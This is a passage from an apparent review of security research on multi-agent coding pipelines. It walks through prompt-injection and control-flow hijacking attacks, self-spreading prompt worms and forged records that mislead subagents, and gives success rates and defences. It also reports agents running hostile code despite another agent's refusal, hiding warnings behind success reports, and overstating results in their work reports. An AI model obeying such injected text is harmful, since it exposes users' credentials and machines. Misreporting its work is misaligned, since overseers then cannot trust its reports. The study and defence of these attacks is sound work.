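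The service can also choose each reply according to the victim's state. Fu and colleagues tested this with an interface that requested network details first, and credentials only after the agent had supplied those details. Three models went through all three stages in each of their 15 trials. The researchers had written the sequence of requests beforehand.

In another test, the reply led the agent to create a new test file containing a version of the hostile instruction. A fresh agent with no shared history ran that file, obeyed the instruction and created another file for the next agent. The chain reached the researchers' limit of five steps with each of three models. Only the first agent needed contact with the attacker's service. This shows that such spread is possible, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often it would happen.

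An attacker who compromises a single service can also reach many of its users. When ten separate agents used the same backend, the attacks succeeded against an average of 8.5 of them with GPT-5.4-mini and 9.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates match those in the single-agent tests on the Python application, as expected, since the ten agents did not interact.

### Warnings and security policies

The easiest defence is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Fu and colleagues tested a general warning that tool output and test failures may contain unsafe instructions, and a detailed policy that restricted specific actions, such as reading secrets, changing permissions or following orders to keep retrying. To measure how much these defences interfered with legitimate work, they paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived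 through the same failing test and, where possible, needed a similar action, such as installing a package the project required.

| Addition to the prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
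| Detailed policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. It helped GPT-5.4-mini mainly against two attacks, the endless retries and the malicious package, but with the malicious package the model also failed to install the legitimate package in every trial. Warnings and security instructions had limited effect in other tests too. In a demonstration by the security company Tenet, agents ran planted code even when told to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, gave Codex explicit security rules while it worked in repositories that contained malicious code. The agent warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the code had run.

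The detailed policy stopped most attacks, but it also kept the models from completing some legitimate requests. It worked perfectly only against the endless retries, which an agent can recognise no matter who asks for them. Both models stopped that attack every time and still completed the legitimate version, a single rebuild. In most other cases, the legitimate and hostile requests called for similar actions. Neither model ever completed the legitimate request to add a login key for the project's release system. GPT-5.4-mini deleted the agent's history for the attacker in 53.3% of trials, but never completed the paired harmless request to delete outdated temporary files.

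The researchers deliberately chose requests that resembled attacks, so the 20.7% does not estimate how much everyday work the model would still do under such a policy. Some of the refusals were also sensible. A careful programmer who saw an error message asking for a new login key would check with a colleague first, but the agent in these trials had nobody to ask. However, the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policy and did not test it against adaptive ones, so the attack success rates of 6.0% and 11.3% under the policy are probably too optimistic.

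Some defences make the agent commit to a plan before it sees any output from its tools. In Lin and colleagues' tests, agents with such defences typically completed less than 12% of their tasks under attack because they could not adapt when a tool failed. Fu and colleagues propose instead tracking which team's component produced a reply and limiting the actions that reply can trigger, but they did not test this.

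### How much access the attacker needs

CARI assumes that the attacker already controls a component that the victim's agent uses. Such an attacker can do harm without injection, for instance by falsifying the component's answers or keeping the data that the agent sends. Injection also gives the attacker a way into another team's computer. That is a modest gain if the teams already have access to each other's systems. It matters more if the component belongs to a contractor or outside supplier who would otherwise see only the requests sent to it.

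For some components on Fu and colleagues' list, the attacker may not need to persuade the agent. An agent that runs a test suite on the victim's machine, for example, also runs any code the attacker has put in it. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 20 real repositories, using code that tried to steal a planted secret. The code succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug, which involves reading more selectively and running fewer unfamiliar files. The case for CARI as a separate threat is therefore strongest for remote services, whose owners can send text to the victim's machine but cannot run code there.

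Some attackers need less access than CARI assumes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Tenet found outsiders could submit false error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from running programs, using a credential that companies publish in their own websites. Such an attacker controls some of the text that a legitimate component passes on, but no component itself. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes how, even without a planted instruction, a security tool's failure can lead an agent to finish its task by another route and leave out the protection that the tool was supposed to provide.

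## How does a hostile instruction pass from one agent to the next?

In the CARI experiments, the agent that read the false error message also carried out the attacker's step, but in a pipeline these can be two different agents. The agent that reads untrusted text may have no shell or passwords, but it reports to an orchestrator that can call agents that have them. In 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit such reports to get agents to run hostile code, even when the individual models would refuse a direct request to do so.

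### How a false status report changes the plan

An orchestrator uses metadata, such as status reports and error messages, to choose the next step. The metadata and the content of the agents' work both reach it as text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. If the contents of a file look like an error report, the orchestrator may respond as if a real error had occurred.

Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a graph in which the nodes are agents and the links show which agents can pass work to each other. A run of the system is a sequence of actions. In control-flow hijacking, the sequence starts normally, but after an agent reads the hostile text, actions that lead to the attacker's goal replace the remaining ones. The attacker doesn't have to add an agent or a link, because the attack uses those the designer has already provided.

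In the example pipeline, suppose that a stranger's issue includes a file that supposedly crashes the library. A hijacked run could bypass the coder and the reviewer:

1. The triage agent opens the file, which contains text that imitates a failed attempt to read it and describes a supposed remedy.
2. The triage agent reports the failure and the remedy to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator looks for an agent that can apply the remedy. It chooses the tester, which can run code.
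4. The tester runs the attacker's code on a machine that holds the password for the test database.

The reviewer never sees this code because nobody has opened a pull request. The triage agent only reported what it found, which a safety-trained model would not obviously refuse to do. The orchestrator then acts as a confused deputy by giving the stranger's text its own authority.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), which sets out a threat model for multi-agent systems, points out that filters on a system's inputs never inspect the messages between its agents. A filter could still catch the hostile file when it arrives, but it would have to recognise an ordinary-looking error report as an attack.

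### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent. In each trial, a user asked the team to look at a web page or file that contained a false error message. The attack succeeded if the team tried to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers had modified the agent that runs code to record the attempt and stop.

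The table shows the results for the main web attack. Each rate for a single model comes from 60 trials, which combined three styles of error message with two wordings of the user's request. The last column shows how often older injection templates worked.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
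| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not tested |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but its averages for AutoGen do not match the rates for the individual models. They match those of a separate test in which the hostile text was in a local file, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two sets of averages. The rates in the table average 49% for MetaGPT and up to 77% for AutoGen.

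When a user directly asked for the same kind of malicious program, GPT-4o never ran it, and GPT-4o mini ran it in 6% of trials. The models' training to refuse harmful requests therefore gave little protection when the request was presented as a step in solving a problem. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks on Magentic-One succeeded slightly more often than its attempts to read a harmless web page.

The near-zero results for the three older templates are less informative than they look, because the researchers designed the new attack for multi-agent systems, while the older templates came from earlier work on other targets. The comparison would have been fairer if they had put the same effort into both. Triedman and colleagues regard control-flow hijacking as fundamentally different from indirect prompt injection, but it fits the usual definition of that term.

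The experiment also did not present the same text both as data and as metadata, so it can't show how much of the success came from imitating an error. Fu and colleagues' comparison of logs with error replies is better evidence on this point, although it involved single agents.

The rates varied widely with small changes in the set-up. MetaGPT's average rate was 3% when the hostile text was in a local file. AutoGen's averages were between 27% and 36% when a screenshot replaced the web page's text. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about a pipeline built today.

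### Refusals that did not stop the attack

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note that nobody should run it because it was dangerous, but a third agent ran it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and put warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator acted on this status report and told the agent to run the code. In another run, the orchestrator itself suspected that the file was unsafe. It created a dummy file to practise a safe way of reading, then used the same method on the real file and ran the attacker's program.

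Triedman and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so these cases only show that one agent's refusal does not necessarily stop the others. Unless the designers mark a refusal as final, the orchestrator may treat it like any other failure and work around it.

### Loops and shared memory

In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations built with another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. It first reproduces the basic attack, in which a web page leads a browsing agent to pass hostile code to an agent that runs it. The later demonstrations show how a hijack can outlast the task that started it.

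In one of them, a web page gets the browsing agent to save a false user preference about how to handle code. When the user later asks about a different page, the agent follows the saved preference and sends the code on that page to be run. Someone who investigates only the second request would not find the page that caused the problem.

Another demonstration uses a loop between two agents. The code-running agent can create web pages, and the browsing agent can visit those pages and send work back. The attacker's first instruction makes the code-running agent create a page containing a second instruction, which the browsing agent reads as new web content. Trail of Bits also added a security check on web content, but the check missed an instruction hidden in the web address that the user had supplied. These working examples have no success rates, so they show that such attacks are possible,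 but not how likely they are to succeed.

### Do agents trust each other more than outsiders?

One explanation for these results is that models are less suspicious of a request from another agent. Researchers tested this in 2025 with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three ways to make each model install malicious software: a direct request from the user, a hidden instruction in a document that the agent retrieved, and a request from another agent. In the third case, the first agent read the hostile document but had no shell access, so it asked a second agent with shell access to install the software.

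In the latest version of the paper, the direct request worked on 17 of 18 models (94.4%) and the document on 15 (83.3%). The request from a peer worked on all 18, including the three that had resisted the document, one of which had also resisted the direct request. An earlier version covered 17 models and reported 41.2% for the direct request, 52.9% for the document and 82.4% for the peer request. The peer request had the highest success rate in both versions, but the document ranked above the direct request in the earlier one.

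The latest version counts a model as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the percentages show how many models can fail, not how often they do. More importantly, the three routes differed in wording. The direct requests and the documents included heavy-handed pressure to obey, which may itself have led models to refuse, whereas the first agent simply passed on the command. The second agent's only job was to carry out such commands. To show that trust in peer agents was responsible, the researchers would have needed to also send the same bare command from a user.

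The peer route was sometimes less effective than the others. In a follow-up test with three models, the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that only checks network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked, but the peer attack failed because the second agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest. The peer attack worked again with a more flexible tool that could start other programs.

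*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message's route matters apart from its wording. Agents received a claim, such as that someone had approved an expense, and could act on it, check it first or do nothing. When the final text stayed the same, changing the route made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the route made a difference for some models but not others.

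The receiving agent got identical messages with no indication of which route they had taken, so that test provides little evidence about how a model treats a known colleague. In a smaller test, the researchers marked a claim as coming from an authenticated agent with delegated authority. This raised the share of false claims that the receiving agent acted on by 33 to 42 percentage points for the two models with valid results, Claude and Nemotron. The share for true claims rose by about as much, so the agents became more trusting but no better at spotting false claims. But in a separate experiment, a verified identity without that authority lowered Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero.

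In these experiments, how much a model relies on a message seems to depend on the model and on how the sender's authority is described in the message. The results therefore don't support a general rule that agents trust their peers. Zhu and colleagues tested false claims, and the pattern may differ for injected instructions, which they did not test.

### What extra agents contribute

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) gave the same task and attack to a single web-using agent and to a team of them, which none of the studies above did. They kept the model, the user's request, the browser and the overall set of tools the same, and built both versions in CrewAI. The team consisted of a dispatcher, a credential manager and five specialists that could pass work to one another.

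In the first attack, the user asked the system to reply to an email and visit the product link in it, which led to a fake login page. In the second, an online shop returned an error at checkout, and a planted forum post offered a false fix that involved uploading the user's login session to the attacker's site. The second attack retests control-flow hijacking on newer models than Triedman and colleagues used. Each figure below comes from 36 trials.

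| Model | Fake login page: single agent | Fake login page: team | False fix: single agent | False fix: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Averaged over the four models, the team was about 13 percentage points more vulnerable to each attack than a single agent. The increase was very large for GPT-5.4 on the fake login page and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the false fix, which each model mostly resisted when it worked alone. Where a single agent already failed nearly every time, there was little room for a team to do worse.

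Based on the logs, splitting the work appears to have caused harm by separating information that could have revealed the attack. In the second attack, one specialist agent downloaded the session data, saved it and handed control back. When another agent later asked the specialist to upload the file, the specialist no longer had the information that the file contained login details. The requesting agent had meanwhile reworded the forum post's instructions as a routine technical task. A single agent would have had the forum post, the sensitive data and the destination in the same context window, giving it a better chance of noticing that they did not belong together.

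GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable to the false fix in a team, but not because the team recognised the attack. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. That mistake would also stop legitimate work.

Adding security instructions helped single agents more than teams. The instructions reduced the false fix's success rate to zero for three of the four models working alone, but for only one of the four teams. Single agents with these instructions often avoided the forum post, while the teams kept reaching it.

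The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of extra agents, but dividing the work also changed the agents' role descriptions and which of them could use each tool. The user had also asked the agents to look for fixes online and apply them, which made the second attack easier. The researchers ran only 12 trials for each combination of model, architecture and defence setting, and tested only one way of organising a team. The tasks were shopping and email, so the size of the effect in a software pipeline is unknown. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

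A third attack, which works only against teams of agents, uses two websites to make two specialists hand a task back and forth until the run crashes. It succeeded in 83% of trials with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user. Malla and Siby counted a trial as a success when it produced a specific error in how CrewAI tracks unfinished tool calls, so another framework might handle the loop differently.

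### Instructions that copy themselves

In control-flow hijacking, the orchestrator passes the attacker's request to an agent that can carry it out. An attacker can also write an instruction that tells each agent to copy it into its output. The text then spreads from agent to agent until it reaches one with the tools or data the attack needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the agents' internal messages, because the first compromised agent passes the text on through its normal channels.

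*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two earlier works with showing that a prompt can spread itself from one agent to the next. Morris II spread a self-copying prompt through a simulated company's email assistants, and Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) spread one directly between the agents of a team. In the second study, infected teams using GPT-4o took harmful actions, such as stealing data or producing scams, more than 80% of the time. More capable models carried out the attack more effectively, presumably because each agent has to follow several instructions and reproduce them accurately.

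In the best-known large-scale result, Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith* (2024), a single manipulated image spread through a simulated population of up to a million agents that could process images. The speed of that spread has little bearing on a software development pipeline, which has far fewer agents and doesn't pair them at random to chat. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-spreading attacks on five models in a copy of the agent platform OpenClaw, but predicts slower and less reliable spread in real use, where channels carry many other messages and some platforms shorten or filter what agents send.

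Instructions can also spread without being copied exactly. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) found that agents mostly passed on their own versions of a hostile instruction. The example pipeline's triage agent and orchestrator would do the same in their summaries and assignments. A filter that searches for repeated text would therefore miss much of the spread.

### "Vaccinating" agents

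Peigné and colleagues tested ways to limit this spread in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started on a legitimate project, one of them received an instruction to cause a reaction that would destroy the lab. The attack succeeded if any agent ordered the laboratory robot to carry out the reaction.

The researchers compared two kinds of defence. The first was safety instructions in the system prompt that told every agent to be careful with suspicious messages. The second was "vaccines", which were false memories of safely handling a hostile request unrelated to the one in the test. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused or stayed alert, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the hostile instruction from spreading.

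A second experiment measured the cost. The researchers gave agents requests that were unusual but harmless and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

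Only the safety instructions tended to reduce collaboration, although the paper's summary says this of the defences in general. The vaccines did not change how often agents accepted harmless requests, and the active vaccine protected at least as well as the instructions. This may be because an example shows the agent what a hostile request looks like, whereas a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual. The experiment did not test this explanation.

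The results differed widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of safety instruction stopped every attack, but the active instruction reduced acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions made the attack more likely to succeed. GPT-4o mini failed in half the runs with or without the passive vaccine. Each combination of model and defence had only 36 runs, and the passive vaccine's average gain of 6.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

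Both measures are also fairly crude. A run counted as safe if the agents stopped communicating or reached the message limit, even if they had accepted the hostile instruction. The acceptance rate measures whether an agent agrees to an odd request, not whether the team finishes its project. The 12 hostile prompts were simple, and nobody adapted them to get around the vaccines. Peigné and colleagues also caution that teams of software agents may behave differently from the agents in their laboratory.

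## Does a strong coordinating agent make up for weaker helper agents?

Malla and Siby ran every agent in a team on the same model, but a company can save money by using an expensive model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones to read the files. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether the orchestrator catches what the cheaper models miss. In Claude Code and Codex, it often did not. With some forged documents, the team gave wrong answers that the orchestrator almost never gave when it read the files itself.

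### Forged records in a file store

The researchers wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. For each fact, an agent had to search a folder of files and choose between two answers. The folder contained one genuine record that supported the right answer, alongside forged files that the researchers had added to support the wrong one. To do the same, an attacker would only need to be able to write a file where the agent will look.

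A careful reader could notice that most of the forgeries were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked an archive reference, which every genuine record carried. One type was a notice that the record had been amended. Another was a comment, signed by a senior archivist, that people had misread the record. A third repeated the false claim in several sources, and a fourth combined all of these in five documents.

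The orchestrator and the cheaper subagent were Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra in Codex, respectively. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to delegate the search. An answer counted as an error only if the agent had answered the same question correctly without the forgery. The table shows errors out of 180, with a dash where the researchers ran no test.

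| Harness and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Cheaper model alone | Orchestrator with cheaper subagent | Orchestrator with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's comment | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's comment | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
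| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The last column is the best evidence that delegation alone did not cause the errors. When the subagent ran on the same model as the orchestrator, the team made almost no errors. Delegation also produced no errors in either product when the folder contained no forgery.

Wang and Mannby found the same contrast in their own simple harness, where teams with a weaker subagent made 553 errors in 900 trials (61%) and teams of equally strong agents made 11 in 540 (2%). The weaker subagents were small or very old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the 61% error rate is a poor guide to teams built today. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports a similar gap without any attacker. In two research systems whose subagents summarised one document at a time, 14.9% of the sampled sentences contained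 mistakes with the small model gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.9% with another model.

The conditions also differed in how the task was worded. An orchestrator that delegated wrote the subagent's assignment itself and tended to ask for a summary of the files, whereas an orchestrator working alone had to choose between two named answers. The researchers designed a control in which the subagent received the original question word for word, but the paper reports no result for it. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because subagents as strong as the orchestrator also worked from its assignments, but it could still have made the task harder for weaker ones.

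### What a summary leaves out

Subagents return summaries by design. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a similar reason for using them, which is that a session can become less reliable when irrelevant output piles up. But a missing reference number looks irrelevant to a subagent that hasn't noticed the forgery, so its summary may not mention it.

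Claude Code lets researchers read the subagent's reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what reached the orchestrator. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing origin in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing origin in only 96 of 180 runs. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the 84 reports that didn't mention it (64%).

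This fits the idea that the summary removed the warning, but two results count against this being the full explanation. Opus 5 did much worse with a report that mentioned the problem than with the file itself, so the orchestrator was also at fault. With the archivist's comment, even fewer reports mentioned the missing origin (55 of 180), yet the team made far fewer errors, and mentioning it made no clear difference. The warnings were not randomly assigned, so reports without them may also have been worse in other ways.

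Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about cause in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* because they changed the handoff directly. In their simulated office tasks, a reviewer correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. A second step turned the finding into a summary or plan, and an executor that saw only this document chose what to do. The document often still mentioned the missing approval, for example as a formality to complete later, but no longer as a reason to stop.

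The researchers then restored four things to 64 such documents: the order to stop, the missing condition, who could grant it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Restoring everything except the order to stop still reduced it to 7.0%. The starting rate was high partly because the experiment's rules told the executor to treat the document as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it. An executor with more freedom might have asked about the approval. Still, the comparison shows that a finding can remain visible in a handoff but no longer affect what the executor does.

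Longer chains of agents lose more of the original meaning. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unverified claims through five small models in turn, each of which wrote a summary for the next. After the fifth summary, 31% of the claims kept their original meaning when the five models were different, and 63% when the same model wrote all five summaries. When the same-model chain instead passed each claim in a structured record with its source, its evidence and a note on whether anything supported it, 97% of claims kept their meaning.

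The format may have contributed as much to that improvement as the record of origin did, since a model that fills in a field labelled "claim" is more likely to copy than one that writes a summary. The models also damaged the record in 6% to 16% of outputs at each step. Having the harness attach the source would be safer than relying on each agent to repeat it.

### When the deciding agent has only the report

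A separate simulation tested whether a strong model at the end of a chain can correct an earlier error. One agent persuaded a worker to abandon a correct answer, and the worker then wrote a report. An aggregator, which combines other agents' work into a final answer, had only that report to work from. Wang and Mannby tested five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators also received the original passage, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still wrong.

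The first result is less damning than it looks, because an aggregator that has one report and nothing to compare it with can do little except repeat it, however capable it is. The test shows that capability does not replace missing evidence. The second result is a best case, because the passage was short, genuine and contained the answer. In the Codex file store, GPT-5.6-sol had access to the genuine record but still accepted the forged correction notice in 172 of 180 trials, because the store also contained the forgery.

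Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found less uniform results with summaries of papers and novels. They replaced one main claim in a subagent's summary with a false one, and 14 models repeated it in 40.1% of cases on average. The main agent could not open the documents. When it answered questions about a long text using only the subagent's report, it adopted the false claim in 94.7% of cases.

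It is still unclear whether models trust a subagent more than other sources. In one of Wang and Mannby's tests, agents accepted the same forged report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Yang and colleagues found almost equal rates, between 37% and 39%, whether the same text came as a subagent's result, from the user or as background material.

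### Quoting the source or being suspicious

Wang and Mannby also tried two defences in a real harness, with 40 trials each. Without a defence, the team made 15 errors. It made three when a checking step required the subagent to quote the original record, and one when the checker was only told that the files might be unreliable. It made none when the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself.

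The difference between three errors and one could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show which defence is better. It does show that a plain warning sometimes works well, unlike the general warnings that Fu and colleagues gave to debugging agents. But the paper does not report how often a suspicious checker rejects a genuine correction, which matters because software maintenance teams have to accept corrections all the time.

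In Yang and colleagues' larger test, suspicion helped much less. Telling six models to compare a subagent's report with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false claims from 39.0% to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct reports also fell, from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered adoption only to 35.2%. Suspicion may have helped less because Yang and colleagues put a false claim into an otherwise normal summary, whereas Wang and Mannby's forgeries had visible flaws that a suspicious agent could find.

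These averages don't capture one advantage of quotations. An ordinary program can check whether the quoted words appear in the file and who last changed that file, so no model has to judge whether the report sounds honest. This check would not expose a false claim quoted accurately from a forged file, but it would show the orchestrator where the claim came from.

### Is a team only as safe as its weakest agent?

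Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety largely follows that of its weakest model, but their results support a narrower claim. They count only two errors in 1,080 trials in which orchestrators read the files themselves, but that count excludes the forgeries that fooled the orchestrators. Across every forgery with the two flaws, the paper's figures add up to 331 errors in 1,980 trials, or 17%.

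Delegation did the most damage when the orchestrator could spot a forgery and the subagent could not. Codex was already wrong about the correction notice nearly every time, so delegation could do little further damage there. When the researchers removed both flaws from that notice, Opus 5 working alone accepted it in 175 trials and GPT-5.6-sol in all 180. These were hardly reading failures, because a flawless correction notice looks exactly like a real one, and a stronger reader helps only when the forgery has a flaw to detect.

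The team's error rate was between those of its two models in all three cases where the researchers measured both. Haiku alone accepted the combined forgery 136 times, against 75 for the team. The team and Haiku also often made errors on different facts. Only five of the team's 20 errors with the archivist's comment in Claude Code were on facts that Haiku had got wrong by itself. Some of this difference is noise, because repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

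Stronger models can be more sceptical of a peer's claims but more easily misled by forged documents. In a simulation with 18 models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up a correct answer every time they were shown a forged document, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 5% of the time. A peer's unsupported claim never changed the first two models' answers, but it changed Llama's in 13% of trials. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data theft through teams of agents, found no consistent pattern for most models as the number of agents changed. It also found that a model's safety when working alone did not predict its safety in a team.

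The experiment also forced the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code, the researchers removed its file tools, so it could not open a suspicious file. In Codex, they could only instruct it not to. Orchestrators took about half as many steps when they delegated, and the researchers suggest that this is because delegation removes the opportunity to verify. But the set-up itself made some of the missing steps impossible. To test the idea, they would have to let some delegating orchestrators check one original record and prevent others from doing so.

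How often teams have this gap in practice depends on their settings. In October 2025, Willison quoted an Anthropic product manager's announcement that Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore, the subagent that searches code in Claude Code. Anthropic changed this around the start of July 2026, and Explore now uses the main session's model, up to Opus (Anthropic, 2026). A session on Opus 5 therefore uses an equally strong model for searches by default, an arrangement that produced no errors in the study. Anyone who runs the more powerful Fable on an ordinary subscription still gets Opus for searches, a combination the study did not test. Developers can also choose Haiku to save money.

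Codex subagents also inherit the main agent's model unless somebody sets a different one. But OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6-terra for reading large amounts of material, and that pairing went from 0 errors to 44. Codex generally delegates only when the user or the project's instructions ask for it.

Finally, the successful attacks were not prompt injections in the strict sense, because the forgeries looked like records and contained no instructions. Wang and Mannby also planted an explicit instruction to automated readers, which the agents resisted in every setting tested. The study therefore shows that a team of agents can produce the attacker's result without any instruction for a filter to find, but not that a cheap subagent makes injected instructions more effective.

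### What code can correct

The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a quick text search, though the paper gives no figures for this test. The attack did carry over to an issue tracker, where the orchestrator alone made no errors in 19 trials but the team made eight in 20. With a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator alone again made no errors in 20 trials, while the team made 10 and 14 respectively. These samples are small, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

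For software work, this suggests that false claims about the code are easier to catch than false claims about its context. If a triage agent names the wrong file for a function, the coder will find out when it opens the file. But tests won't reveal that the triage agent misreported what the maintainers decided last year.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found the same divide with accidental errors. When they gave agents real instruction files that contained outdated paths, the agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because they noticed the missing folder and searched for the right one. But using the wrong coding style breaks nothing, and in an earlier experiment that they cite, Claude Code and Codex followed an instruction file that contradicted the project's existing style in 90.1% of choices.

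Even when a claim can be checked, someone has to look at the result of the check. In 19 of 40 runs with an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests, but the command looked successful because of how the model had shortened the output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted inaccurate claims in coding agents' reports and found that 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. An orchestrator deciding whether to merge should therefore get both the tester's account and the test program's own output, including the number of tests that ran. These findings don't establish whether a dedicated reviewer or tester would catch hostile code.

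The results also support paying for a stronger model to read outsiders' text, at least where a decision depends on details in that text. A cheap model is less risky for finding files that a stronger agent will then open itself. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a merge or a release, the orchestrator can read the few original passages that matter and rely on summaries for the rest, which keeps most of the savings.

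But giving the orchestrator the original text exposes the agent with the most authority directly to a stranger's words, which could help an attacker attempting control-flow hijacking. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol ignored the one kind of explicit instruction in this study, but the researchers did not adapt it to get past them. To reduce the risk, a team can have the report checked against the source by an agent without permission to merge or start other agents.

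## Do reviewer, tester and security agents catch malicious code?

In the file-store experiments, no agent was assigned to look for attacks. Many software pipelines have a reviewer and a tester, and some add a security agent to look for threats. These checks are essential if an attacker has hijacked the coder. In experiments, capable reviewers caught most malicious code, but tests rarely revealed it, and misleading comments could make a reviewer drop a correct finding.

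### Adding a reviewer and a tester

*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) compares three teams of agents: a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with both a reviewer and a tester. Each team solved the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. The researchers acted as an attacker who could change the code after the coder had written it, and inserted a function designed to send a password file to an outside server. They inserted it either once per problem or, in what they call continued access, each time the coder produced a new version. They then counted how often the function was still in the final code.

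The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over three runs.

| Team | Function survived, one-time access | Function survived, continued access | Model calls without an attack | Model calls with continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.48% | 100% | 347 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.42% | 6.71% | 529 | 1,153 |

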